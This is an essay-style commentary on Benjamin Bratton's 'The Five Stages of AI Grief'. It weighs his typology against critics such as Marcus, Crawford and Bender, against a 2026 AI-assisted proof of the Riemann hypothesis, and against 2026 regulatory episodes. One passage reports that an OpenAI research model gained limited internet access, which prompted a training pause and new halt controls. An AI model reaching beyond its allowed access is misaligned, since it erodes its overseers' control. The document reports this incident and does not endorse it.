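# Benjamin Bratton's essay "The Five Stages of AI Grief"

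## What the essay argues and what Bratton himself believes

The American philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton published the essay *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* in Noema, a magazine of ideas, on June 20, 2024. In it, he sorts Western reactions to artificial intelligence into denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance, the five stages that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in dying patients. He finds all five inadequate and recommends a different stance he calls Non-Grief.

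Bratton is a professor at the University of California, San Diego. His best-known book, *The Stack: On Software and Sovereignty*, describes the world's computing systems as an "accidental megastructure" that upsets the older division of the world into sovereign territories. Since 2022 he has directed Antikythera, a research program on the philosophy of computation. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, incubates Antikythera and publishes Noema, as Bratton states in the essay. He is also a visiting researcher at Google, in a group led by Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, with whom he has written about AI.

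### Earlier writing on AI

Much of the 2024 essay grew out of work Bratton had been doing for almost a decade. In February 2015 he published "Outing A.I." in The New York Times, and a longer version became a chapter in Pasquinelli's collection *Alleys of Your Mind* (2015). He criticized the habit of judging machines by their likeness to people, which goes back to the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine able to pass for a human in conversation should count as intelligent. Bratton borrowed a standard AI textbook's comparison with airplanes, which engineers agree can fly without asking whether they can fool birds. He was already writing about "Copernican traumas", discoveries that remove humans from a privileged place in their picture of the world, and he considered them priceless achievements.

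In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, in *The Model Is The Message* (2022), rejected the claim but thought most of his critics had missed that LaMDA showed a real form of intelligence, though not the one he imagined. It produced its answers by modelling what Lemoine expected of it. They also warned against "premature ontologization", which means treating the first or most visible use of a technology as the limit of what it can become. Non-Grief rests on the same warning. A critic who makes this error goes from describing what AI does to declaring what AI is.

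Bratton then turned to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers, users or society intend. In *After Alignment*, a lecture he gave in London in June 2023 and that Antikythera published, he accepted alignment as a tactic for making machines useful but thought it too narrow to guide the long-term development of intelligence. He proposed that it run both ways, with AI taking on what is wise in human culture and culture adjusting to what AI reveals. He has kept to this view. Antikythera's *The Singularity will not be Singular + The Stack Decade* (2026) announced a San Francisco talk in which he would argue for "bidirectional alignment" and for open, decentralized AI.

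### From Copernicus to grief

The essay's argument starts from Sigmund Freud. In *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, Freud (1917) argued that people resisted his theories more because of their feelings than because they failed to understand them. He wrote that scientific research had wounded humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus dealt the cosmological blow by showing that the earth is not the center of the universe. Darwin and his collaborators dealt the biological blow by showing that humans descend from animals. Psychoanalysis dealt the psychological blow, which Freud considered the most painful, by showing that much of mental life is unconscious and that the ego "is not master in its own house". Freud knew that Aristarchus of Samos had proposed in the third century BC that the earth moves around the sun, but he held that the blow came only when the idea gained general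 recognition.

Bratton credits Freud with the word "trauma" for these events. In the 1917 paper, at least in its 1920 English translation, Freud wrote of blows, wounds and an injury, and he linked Copernicus's name only to the cosmological case. The word "trauma" leads more naturally to grief, which Bratton wants to discuss next, than a blow to self-love, which suggests hurt pride.

Bratton adds neuroscience and biotechnology to Freud's list, and then AI, which he calls a Copernican trauma "in the making". In this case, people painfully discover that intelligence is not unique to humans and is not what it feels like from the inside. Bratton argues that people grieve for a lost belief of this kind much as they grieve for a person, so Kübler-Ross's stages offer a way to sort what they say.

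This reasoning has a weakness. Grief is a plausible explanation for reactions to what AI reveals, but a much less obvious one for reactions to its effects. Bratton himself stresses that insights like Copernicus's reveal the world without altering it. AI systems also do things in the world, and someone can object to what they do without any injury to their self-image. Bratton is aware of this difference. In a 2023 lecture that Antikythera published, he used the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's distinction between instrumental technologies, which matter for their effects, and epistemological ones such as the telescope, which matter for what people learn through them. He placed computation in both groups.

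In Bratton's scheme, AI Denial covers claims that AI is not real, not intelligent or not important. AI Anger is treating AI as a threat or a symbol of power that people must resist. AI Bargaining is the belief that ethics, law and alignment can bring AI under control. AI Depression is the belief that AI leads to catastrophe, whether extinction or political and economic ruin. AI Acceptance is the view that machine intelligence is the inevitable result of deeper evolutionary forces.

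### What grief research says about stages

Kübler-Ross first described the stages in *On Death and Dying* (1969), based on interviews with terminally ill patients rather than bereaved people. One chapter dealt with the patients' families, but she took up bereavement as a subject of its own only decades later. Avis, Stroebe and Schut (2021) review later research in *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet*. One study found that people's emotional wellbeing moved back and forth after a loss instead of passing through stages. Other researchers disputed that everyone reaches acceptance. Kübler-Ross herself wrote, in a 2005 book with David Kessler, that the stages "are not stops on some linear timeline in grief".

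The idea that grief follows a fixed sequence is still popular. Avis and colleagues found the five stages on 44 of 72 websites about grief, and only 26 of those warned that the stages need not come in order. *Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People's Needs* (2026) reports that 94.8% of respondents in an Italian survey of care professionals, teachers and the general public believed that grief moves through a predictable series of stages. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* offers one explanation, which is that people want a life to follow a progression, even at its end.

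Bratton guards against most of this. He writes that his stages come in no particular order and that he is offering a typology, not a psychological diagnosis. People hold mixed positions, and he notes that Denial and Anger often occur in the same sentence. Each stage contains some truth and some self-deception. He also says his criticism doesn't mean that AI carries no real risks, or that its present commercial form is bound to do more good than harm. He discusses only Western reactions, which he considers less universal than Westerners suppose. In his 2023 lecture he gave examples of other views, saying that AI was associated with the mass mobilization of industry in China under Deng Xiaoping and with the rationalization of government in the Soviet Union.

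Bratton's disclaimer about the order of the stages is more convincing than his claim that he is not diagnosing anyone. He says outright that Acceptance is not necessarily better than the rest, and nothing in his argument depends on people moving from one stage to another, although a list ending in acceptance looks like a path toward maturity. The word "stages" also implies an order whatever an author says about it, as Avis and colleagues point out for the original model. His claim about diagnosis is harder to believe because he writes that people choose among these positions because a position feels right, suits their politics or flatters them, which is a psychological explanation of their beliefs. Whether that explanation counts against the beliefs is a separate question, which his critics have taken up.

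### Acceptance and the case for inevitability

Acceptance is the stage nearest to Bratton's own view. He starts by asking whether AI belongs to human history, as one more thing people decided to make, or whether human history belongs to a longer process of evolution that was going to produce machine intelligence anyway. The success of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, makes the question concrete. Engineers who trained machines on human language may have invented one useful technique among many, or they may have come upon a general property of intelligence that would have worked for whoever tried it first. In the second case, Bratton suggests, the inventors of AI are less like Prometheus and more like people who happened to be present.

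He supports the idea with cases from the history of technology. He asks whether a species that can form abstractions and communicate them is bound to develop something like writing, and whether someone was going to combine calculus, mass-produced machinery and Leibniz's binary logic into a computer once all three existed. Once people began to connect computers and settled on one clumsy but workable protocol, he argues, something like the internet was going to happen. In each case, once certain ingredients come together, a certain kind of thing will appear sooner or later, but its name, date and details are close to accidental. Some kind of clock face was likely, for example, but clock hands turn clockwise because an arbitrary choice became fixed. The ingredients for AI were digital computers, some understanding of biological neural networks, a great deal of text and cheap, fast hardware.

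The best evidence for a claim like this is independent repetition. Writing arose separately in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica, and Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, so neither invention depended on one person or one culture. Later cases, such as the computer and the internet, are harder to check because the world was by then so connected that there were few independent attempts to compare.

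To illustrate the argument with numbers that are not Bratton's, suppose that once the ingredients exist, each decade brings a 10% chance that somebody succeeds. The chance of at least one success within *n* decades is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after ten decades and 96% after thirty. Even a modest chance becomes near certainty if people keep trying for long enough, but the date could still vary by centuries, and the calculation holds only while the ingredients stay in place. The Antikythera mechanism, which gave Bratton's program its name, shows how long the wait can be. It is a Greek astronomical calculator from about 200 BC that divers recovered from a shipwreck, and Bratton describes it as a primordial computer. Modern computers came some two thousand years later. The argument also has a selection problem, because a list of inventions that arrived cannot include those that had their ingredients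 and never came.

Bratton himself has reservations about what people gain from believing in inevitability. If the world could not have been otherwise, nobody was free, so nobody is guilty and nobody need be disappointed. He wonders whether this is acceptance or only acquiescence, and says that people in this stage are in a hurry to abdicate.

### Non-Grief

Non-Grief takes the long view without taking comfort in it. Bratton holds that powerful people make decisions, but within constraints they may not notice. He sees today's AI as neither the end point of the process nor a fixed cause of what comes next, and he is certain that future AI will take another form. He thinks philosophy should revise our ideas of life, technology and intelligence in light of what we learn from AI, without hope or dread.

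Bratton relies on the astrobiologist Sara Walker, with whom Antikythera collaborates, for his revision of "life". In *AI Is Life*, Walker uses the word for any object that only evolution and selection can produce, and reserves "alive" for things actively carrying on that process. A dead cat and a pencil are therefore both life, though neither is alive. Ravens could not exist without dinosaurs and the evolution of feathers, and ChatGPT could not exist without apes whose descendants developed language, so both belong to one lineage about 3.8 billion years long. Walker suggests that "thinking" technologies may be the next major transition in that lineage, comparable to the step from single cells to multicellular organisms.

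Bratton's other guide is James Lovelock, the scientist who developed the Gaia hypothesis with Lynn Margulis. The hypothesis holds that living things and the Earth form a self-regulating system. By Bratton's account, Lovelock in his last book, *Novacene*, calmly expected life as we know it to give way to nonbiological intelligence, and was content with that. Bratton shares his calm. Human intelligence, he writes, has always existed in language and the other structures through which people communicate, as well as in individual brains, and he sees no reason to think that its evolution should stop with one species of primate. He calls this the happiest news possible.

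Non-Grief is strongest as a warning against judging AI by its current products and less convincing as reassurance. Bratton states that advanced machine intelligence does not suggest human extinction, but the evolutionary picture does not support this claim. Walker notes that life has at times failed to keep conditions on Earth in balance, and that large-scale extinctions followed. AI could belong to the same lineage as ravens and still be very bad for them or for people. Lovelock's contentment with humans being succeeded is also not evidence that they will keep their place.

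### Does Bratton think AI was inevitable?

Near the start of the essay, Bratton speaks for those who see machine intelligence as an "overdetermined" consequence of deeper developments, meaning that it had more than enough causes. Later he faults Acceptance for taking comfort in inevitability. His earlier work is similarly divided. In the chapter in Pasquinelli's collection, he rejected both the view that technology is an unstoppable historical force and the view that it simply extends human wishes. In the 2023 lecture that Antikythera published, he called himself "something of a technological determinist", provided that "technology" is defined broadly enough.

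Bratton resolves the contradiction by separating AI in some form from the AI we now have. Some kind of AI may have been bound to appear, but it did not have to be chatbots from a few large companies, trained on whatever text was available. So someone can call machine intelligence overdetermined without excusing anything about its present state.

This distinction does not quite separate Non-Grief from Acceptance, however, because Bratton also builds it into Acceptance. There he lists the ingredients of AI, asks whether they would lead to "eventually, something", and adds that this need not be today's AI. Someone in Acceptance can therefore agree with him about the facts. They still differ in attitude, because Bratton wants to keep asking what could be otherwise and that person has stopped.

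An open question like that calls for an explanation of who or what decides the answer, and the essay offers little. Bratton considers the possibility that politics controls the evolution of machine intelligence no more than it controls the evolution of natural intelligence. If that were literally true, it would matter little that AI might take many forms, since nobody could choose among them. He does not seem to believe it literally, since he said in the 2023 lecture that it was essential for humans to "orient" AI toward a viable future for the planet. In 2026 he also argued for open and decentralized systems, which is a preference about who should build AI and how.

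## Denial and anger: critics who say AI is not intelligent or must be resisted

Bratton describes three forms of AI Denial. Phenomenological critics say that a machine without a body or human experience cannot be intelligent. Political critics reject AI because of who makes it. Procedural critics predicted that a particular technique would fail, above all deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. Bratton still thinks doubt is a sensible first response to anything that looks unprecedented, and that precise criticism of early AI, which ran on hand-written logical rules, helped lead to deep learning.

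### Bodies, minerals and parrots

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began making the phenomenological case in the 1960s. He argued that people act through bodily skill and a feel for what matters in a situation, which no set of rules can capture. Someone making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen does not first list every fact about the room and then work out which ones are relevant. Dreyfus was attacking the rule-based AI of his day, so he belongs among the critics to whom Bratton says the field owes something.

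Bratton objects to the claim, which later critics built on Dreyfus's work, that AI "can't really be intelligent because it doesn't have a body". He calls it anthropocentric because it treats every difference between a machine and a person as a measure of the machine's stupidity. He also jokes that people who point out that AI can't write a great opera usually can't write one either. The joke is a valid objection to using opera as a test of intelligence, but not to Dreyfus, who was interested in ordinary competence that nearly everyone has.

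Kate Crawford, an Australian researcher and the author of *Atlas of AI*, says that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". Bratton mocked this denial in 2024 without naming her. He named her in a second Noema essay, *Is European AI A Lost Cause?*, published in September 2025 after the two had argued on a panel in Venice. He quotes her explanation that AI is "both embodied and material, made from natural resources, fuel, human labor", among other things, and answers that this is exactly what "artificial" means. By his account, her reason for denying that AI is intelligent is that it only predicts what comes next from patterns in data, in the service of whatever goal it has. He answers that thinkers from the psychologist William James to present-day neuroscientists have put prediction at the center of intelligence.

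Much of this quarrel is about words. Crawford and Bratton agree that AI depends on mines, power stations and human work, and that it operates by prediction. Crawford denies that AI is artificial because she rejects a picture of it as clean and immaterial, which is compatible with Bratton calling it artificial in the sense that people made it. They disagree more substantively over "intelligent", because Bratton's answer shows only that prediction is part of intelligence. Few people would call a weather model intelligent, though it also predicts. Bratton would still need to say what else intelligence requires and whether AI has it.

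*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to how they combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper warns that because people readily find meaning in fluent text, they would credit such systems with an understanding they lack. Much of it concerns other problems with ever-larger models, including energy use and the prejudices that models absorb from the internet. Bratton finds it remarkable that anyone would compare AI with parrots to show that it isn't intelligent, since parrots are intelligent animals. He is right about parrots, but the comparison relies on their familiar image as creatures that repeat speech without understanding it.

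Bender (2026) also questions the field's name, arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The 1955 proposal that introduced the term covered topics including programming languages, neural networks and self-improving machines. It presented the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence as a "conjecture", so, Bender says, its authors never had to defend it. Someone can accept all of this and still ask what a particular system can do.

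### AI Lysenkoism

Bratton's next target is an unnamed writer who supposedly concludes that neural networks are a ruse perpetrated by neoliberalism. This is probably Matteo Pasquinelli, the philosopher who edited the 2015 collection that includes Bratton's early chapter on AI. In 2025 Bratton included him in a list of AI's critics. In *How to Make a Class* (2021), Pasquinelli argued that the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote the first systematic treatise on artificial neural networks, in a 1952 book on the mind. Hayek's theory of the mind, in which many connected units sort the world into classes without central direction, supported his view of the market. Another candidate is the historian Orit Halpern, who found in *The Future will not be Calculated* (2022) that Hayek and two pioneers of neural networks shared a belief that minds, machines and economies could all adapt without government.

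If Bratton means either of them, "ruse" is a caricature. Both wrote histories of an idea and the politics it served, and the idea could still be correct. Pasquinelli's later book, *The Eye of the Master* (2023), argues that AI imitates the organization of labor and social relations rather than the biology of the brain. That is a claim about what engineers copied, and it doesn't settle how well AI works.

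Bratton calls the most extreme form of political denial "AI Lysenkoism." Trofim Lysenko was the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics on ideological grounds and, with Stalin's support, did lasting damage to Soviet biology. An AI Lysenkoist similarly refuses to acknowledge something real because of anti-capitalist commitments. In 2025 Bratton wrote of the "Lysenkoist reflexes" of critics who cannot accept that large capitalist platforms might invent something fundamentally important.

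To support this charge, Bratton would need to point to critics who deny what AI can do because of who built it. He quotes an anonymous colleague who remarked that the people who like AI are Elon Musk and the Israeli army, but the colleague could distrust AI for that reason and still believe that it works very well. Some anti-capitalist writers clearly do believe that. *Toward AI Realism*, an essay in the Marxist journal Spectre, states that AI "is not the product of a grand conspiracy" and that recent advances surprised almost the whole capitalist world. The comparison with Lysenko is also lopsided, because he had the backing of a police state and AI's critics do not.

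### Can AI be fake and dangerous at once?

Bratton also complains that political denial contradicts itself. He says critics claim in the same sentence that AI isn't real and that society must stop it at all costs. He suggests on their behalf that they care about what AI does rather than what it is, but he thinks they judge its effects from a carefully filtered set of bad examples.

AI can be both "fake" and dangerous if "fake" means that a system can't do what its sellers promise. An employer that buys software that is bad at judging applicants may turn people away because of it, and the worse the software judges, the more harm it does. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known critic of large language models, made this point in December 2024 in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, a reply to the technology journalist Casey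 Newton. Newton had set the view that AI is fake against the view that it is real and dangerous, which Marcus called a false dichotomy. Marcus wrote that a "stupid AI that is blind to facts" can still produce propaganda, and that armed forces can use an unreliable one to choose targets.

The claims do conflict when the danger depends on the ability that the critic denies. A critic can't consistently hold that chatbots will never write well and that they will put good writers out of work by writing just as well. The critic could still argue that chatbots threaten writers' jobs, because a publisher may settle for worse writing that costs almost nothing.

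### The Marcus Loop

Marcus is Bratton's example of procedural denial, in which critics bet their reputations against a technique and then cannot admit that it works. Bratton's co-author Blaise Agüera y Arcas named the pattern the Marcus Loop. As Bratton describes it, the critic goes through these steps:

1. He says that some achievement is impossible for AI.
2. AI achieves it, and he finds a reason why it doesn't really count.
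3. He predicts that the technology will fail any day now.
4. It spreads instead, and he says that it is bad for society.
5. He exaggerates, argues online and never concedes that he was wrong.

Bratton adds that since 2015 Marcus has considered deep learning to be six months from exhaustion. Bratton gives no example of something Marcus called impossible that then happened, so the Loop needs checking against what Marcus wrote.

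Marcus says he has criticized neural networks in public since 1992. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he stood by an early warning that deep learning would be no panacea, but denied hating it. He was harsher about GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, quotes him calling its failures "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". In 2022 Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but thought it still lacked any model of the world. He offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access.

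Alexander declined the bet because he expected the same result. He pointed out that each model had solved more problems than the last, and that Marcus could name no kind of reasoning problem that later models would never solve. He also tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Marcus had picked a bet he was nearly sure to win, so winning it would have revealed little about how far the technique could go.

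By December 2024, Marcus was willing to "bet a lot" that language models were reaching diminishing returns "now or very soon". He thought AI would eventually be as capable as people, but that this would require new ideas, with language models as one tool among several.

The first step of the Loop fits this record badly, because Marcus mostly said that existing systems failed and that more data would not fix them. He also didn't turn to social harm as a fallback once AI had spread, since he holds that language models are overrated and dangerous at the same time. He told Newton that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns was reason to prepare, which is at least a partial concession. The third step fits much better, since he has repeatedly expected deep learning to stall and it has kept improving.

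Marcus does not appear to have answered Bratton directly, but his reply to Newton addresses the same issue. He wrote that of course AI is real, and that he uses speech recognition and satellite navigation almost every day. He disputes the idea that bigger language models alone will lead to general intelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended Marcus and Davis on different grounds. He sees their puzzles as scientific tests of how a model works rather than bets about the future. A model that fails them may be a poor theory of the human mind but still perform as well as one by other means, just as an airplane flies differently from a bird. Bratton also made the airplane comparison in 2015. On this reading, Marcus could be right about minds even if he misjudged what engineers would achieve.

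### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it had become the most famous open problem in mathematics. If each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, adding up these chances would give an estimate of how many primes there are up to *n*. The hypothesis implies that the true count never differs from this estimate by much more than √*n*. Up to a million, √*n* is 1,000 and the estimate is off by about 130.

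Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) turned the 2021 phrase into a joke, but some readers missed it and scolded him for insulting the models.

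A skeptic would have trouble arguing that an AI company chose the Riemann Hypothesis because it suited its system. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky added that forecasters a week earlier had still expected a proof in 2035.

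Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but cautioned against making too much of it. He pointed out that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. It also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compared the result to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. He also complained that the proof ran to 250,000 pages, a figure he got from Alpöge. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge then admitted the number was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages.

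This comes close to the second step of the Loop, but some of the reasons are good. Alpöge did steer the search, but he also credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), so the model did more than carry out his instructions. The comparison with Deep Blue is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model. Marcus's point about checking is stronger. Aaronson notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have had to be retracted. Today's models can produce both extraordinary proofs and wrong ones, and outside mathematics people seldom have a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones.

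The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede reject the proof on other grounds. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they hold that a proof must give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code do not. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. This lack of insight is a reason to want an explanation as well as a proof, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is still open or that Claude contributed no reasoning. Other people refused to believe the news. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes how many of them spread a supposed debunking of the proof, which is a clear case of what Bratton calls AI Denial.

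Several of the denials Bratton lists had proved false by 2026. AI is not glorified autocomplete, if that means it can only rearrange what people have already written. The prediction that statistical learning could never support long chains of correct reasoning was also wrong. If "stochastic parrot" means a system limited in these ways, the phrase no longer describes the best models.

A proof about prime numbers doesn't refute the other denials. It is no evidence that Claude has feelings or experiences. It also provides little evidence about the skill Dreyfus discussed, such as coping in an unfamiliar kitchen, because mathematics is among the kinds of thinking least connected to bodily life. Bratton lists "AI has no emotions" as a symptom of denial, yet in 2022 he and Agüera y Arcas rejected the claim that Google's chatbot LaMDA was conscious. By grouping this statement with "AI is a passing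 fad", he makes a reasonable view about experience look as mistaken as a bad forecast.

### Anger on the right, left and center

Bratton thinks AI Anger is often a reaction to what AI means more than to what it does. He traces it to the 2010s, when Berlin activists campaigned to keep Google out of their neighborhood and the American writer Douglas Rushkoff published *Throwing Rocks at the Google Bus*. In February 2024, during Lunar New Year, a crowd in San Francisco set fire to a driverless car. Bratton places this in the same tradition, in which "David attacks Goliath so that he may be David". He offers no evidence of what the crowd was thinking, and a single incident is weak support for a theory about ideology.

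Bratton writes that the religious right sees AI as a threat to the soul, a spark that God gave to humans, and fights it in the name of dignity. He says its arguments repeat older ones against heliocentrism, evolution and in vitro fertilization. The left sees the spark as a vital political force, and the center sees it as a human history under siege or near its end. He argues that all three are defending their own version of human exceptionalism, the belief that humans stand apart from the rest of nature. He says they also want their side to "win AI", and that they use the same algorithms they oppose to sharpen their views.

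The religious objection doesn't depend on the belief that only humans are intelligent. Christians have traditionally believed in angels, who are intelligent but not human, without thinking that angels make human life less sacred. Someone who bases human dignity on being made in God's image can accept that machines reason well and still object to a hospital or an army that treats people as data.

Writers on the left often talk about particular uses of AI. e-flux's *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* connects AI with the assault on Gaza and describes the technology as machinery for neutralizing labor and "the racial other". New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines* raises concerns about AI in schools that were already close to collapse and in healthcare, where mistakes may do more harm. It calls scenarios of AI apocalypse "a distraction from the disaster that is already upon us".

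Some objections to AI, most plainly those about labor, don't depend on whether it is intelligent. Cybernetic Forests' *Is the Media Studies Cabal in the Room With Us Right Now?*, a reply to Bratton's 2025 essay, attributes most online hostility to AI to illustrators and writers whose work AI companies used to train models and who now fear for their careers. An illustrator could accept everything Bratton says about the evolution of intelligence and still object when a company trains a model on her drawings without paying her and sells cheaper images.

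Critics raise similar objections about surveillance and concentrated power. Spectre points out that people have lived with facial recognition cameras, predictive policing and autonomous drones for at least a decade. In *The Nooscope manifested*, Pasquinelli and Joler (2020) describe AI as an instrument for extracting knowledge, and the AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) argues for public investment that would challenge the power of large technology companies instead of entrenching it. These objections don't require humans to be special or AI to be fake, and many of them become more pressing as AI improves. For example, a face-recognition system that rarely fails is more useful to a government hunting protesters than one that often does.

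Bratton concedes that people have good grounds to distrust AI in its present form. His case is stronger against critics who reject AI in any form. An essay from Boston Review, reposted by More Dark Than Shark, describes a small but growing group of "refuseniks" who consider AI a colonialist and racist project, so tainted by its Cold War origins that no reform could redeem it. Evidence that police misuse facial recognition, or that publishers underpay illustrators, supports changing the law, the ownership or the use of these systems, but it can't establish that AI is beyond reform. A critic who concludes that AI can never be different makes the error that Bratton and Agüera y Arcas called premature ontologization.

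## Bargaining and depression: ethics, regulation, alignment and fear of extinction

People in AI Bargaining accept that AI is real and powerful but expect to control it. Bratton calls this the preferred posture of the political and legal establishment and the consensus of the technology industry's "sensible center". He thinks this position makes sense if AI is only the latest digital tool. But if machine intelligence is a new phase in the evolution of intelligence, he considers taming it through policy an aspiration at best.

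### Human-centered AI and political solutionism

Bratton opens the essay with two examples. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, commissioned a wooden effigy of "unaligned" AI and burned it at a company retreat. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who directs Stanford's institute for Human-Centered AI, published a memoir that the Financial Times praised as a plea for keeping humanity at the center of technological change. Bratton sees the same unease in both examples, that AI feels out of control and that people suspect they never controlled complex technologies in the first place.

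Li's program is more specific than the slogan. In a 2018 New York Times essay, "How to Make A.I. That's Good for People", she set three goals: AI should reflect more of the depth of human intelligence, it should enhance people instead of replacing them, and concern for its effects on people should guide its development at every step. Bratton has objected since 2015 to taking the human mind as the model for machines. That objection applies to the first goal but much less to the last. A hospital, for example, can study how a diagnostic system affects its patients without assuming that all intelligence must resemble ours.

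He also says that AI ethics traces bad outcomes to the "miscalibrated intentions" of clearly defined actors. Some work in the field does, but "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), one of its best-known papers, discusses prejudices that models absorb from their training text without anyone intending it.

Bratton is also critical of citizens' assemblies and "working with communities". He describes them as polls of what people want and don't want, whose results organizers feed into the process as though the future of AI would respond in proportion. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried something similar. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, and the new model showed less social bias while performing about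 as well. People can therefore use public opinion to change a model, but one experiment can't settle Bratton's doubt about whether such changes add up to steering AI over decades.

Bratton calls the wider error "political solutionism", by analogy with the familiar complaint that engineers expect technology to solve every problem. A political solutionist believes that politicizing something will bring it under political control, even if it develops on a timescale that has little to do with current events. Bratton suspects that when members of Congress hold hearings on AI for the cameras, they are partly persuading themselves that they are in charge. He thinks AI is more likely to overhaul or absorb today's governments than to be directed by them.

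Bratton's main historical argument contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. He says treaties could govern nuclear weapons because everyone understood their destructive effects, whereas nobody yet understands the effects of AI or even what AI is. But governments regulated nuclear weapons without fully understanding them. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom recalls in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom also wrote there that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war were not well known, more than thirty years after governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

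Bostrom makes a more practical point, that nuclear weapons are easier to regulate than some other technologies because making them takes rare isotopes and large, identifiable plants. Training the most advanced AI models likewise takes huge data centers that are hard to hide, but a finished model is a set of files, and a government can't recall copies once they have spread.

### Three attempts to steer AI in 2026

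On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. A June executive order on government access to new models had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

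OpenAI voluntarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Under the EU's AI Act, duties for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

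The American order is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments only make a show of controlling AI, since officials took a leading company's best products off the market for nineteen days. The European delay fits Bratton's argument much better, because legislators wrote rules for AI and then postponed them before most had taken effect.

All three cases, however, involve control of companies, which Bratton rightly separates from control of the technology. Anthropic's withdrawal didn't erase anyone's knowledge of how to build such models, and OpenAI's rivals could keep training while it paused. Companies can also drop voluntary promises. In an exchange that Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's safety record, complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance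 about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Even so, controlling companies matters a great deal while only a few can build the most advanced systems. What these companies do now affects which safeguards exist, who gets access and what later developers copy. Bratton warns that intervening in something so poorly understood will have unintended consequences, but so will leaving it alone.

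### Alignment and the "obsequious mirror"

Bratton thinks the alignment project depends on faith that human values are self-evident, discoverable, constructive and universal. He expects the project to produce AI that is as humanlike as possible, an "obsequious mirror version of its user".

People who work on alignment have long known that values differ. Daniel Bashir explains that the philosopher Iason Gabriel separates the technical challenge of aligning AI with values from the question of whose values to choose. Gabriel compares six possible goals for alignment, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. He argues that because people disagree about morality, the task is to find principles they could still accept as fair. This may prove impossible, but Gabriel starts from the disagreement that Bratton accuses the field of missing.

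OpenAI avoids the question in a different way. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its public document on how its models should behave, the company says it wants to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Otherwise, it writes, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

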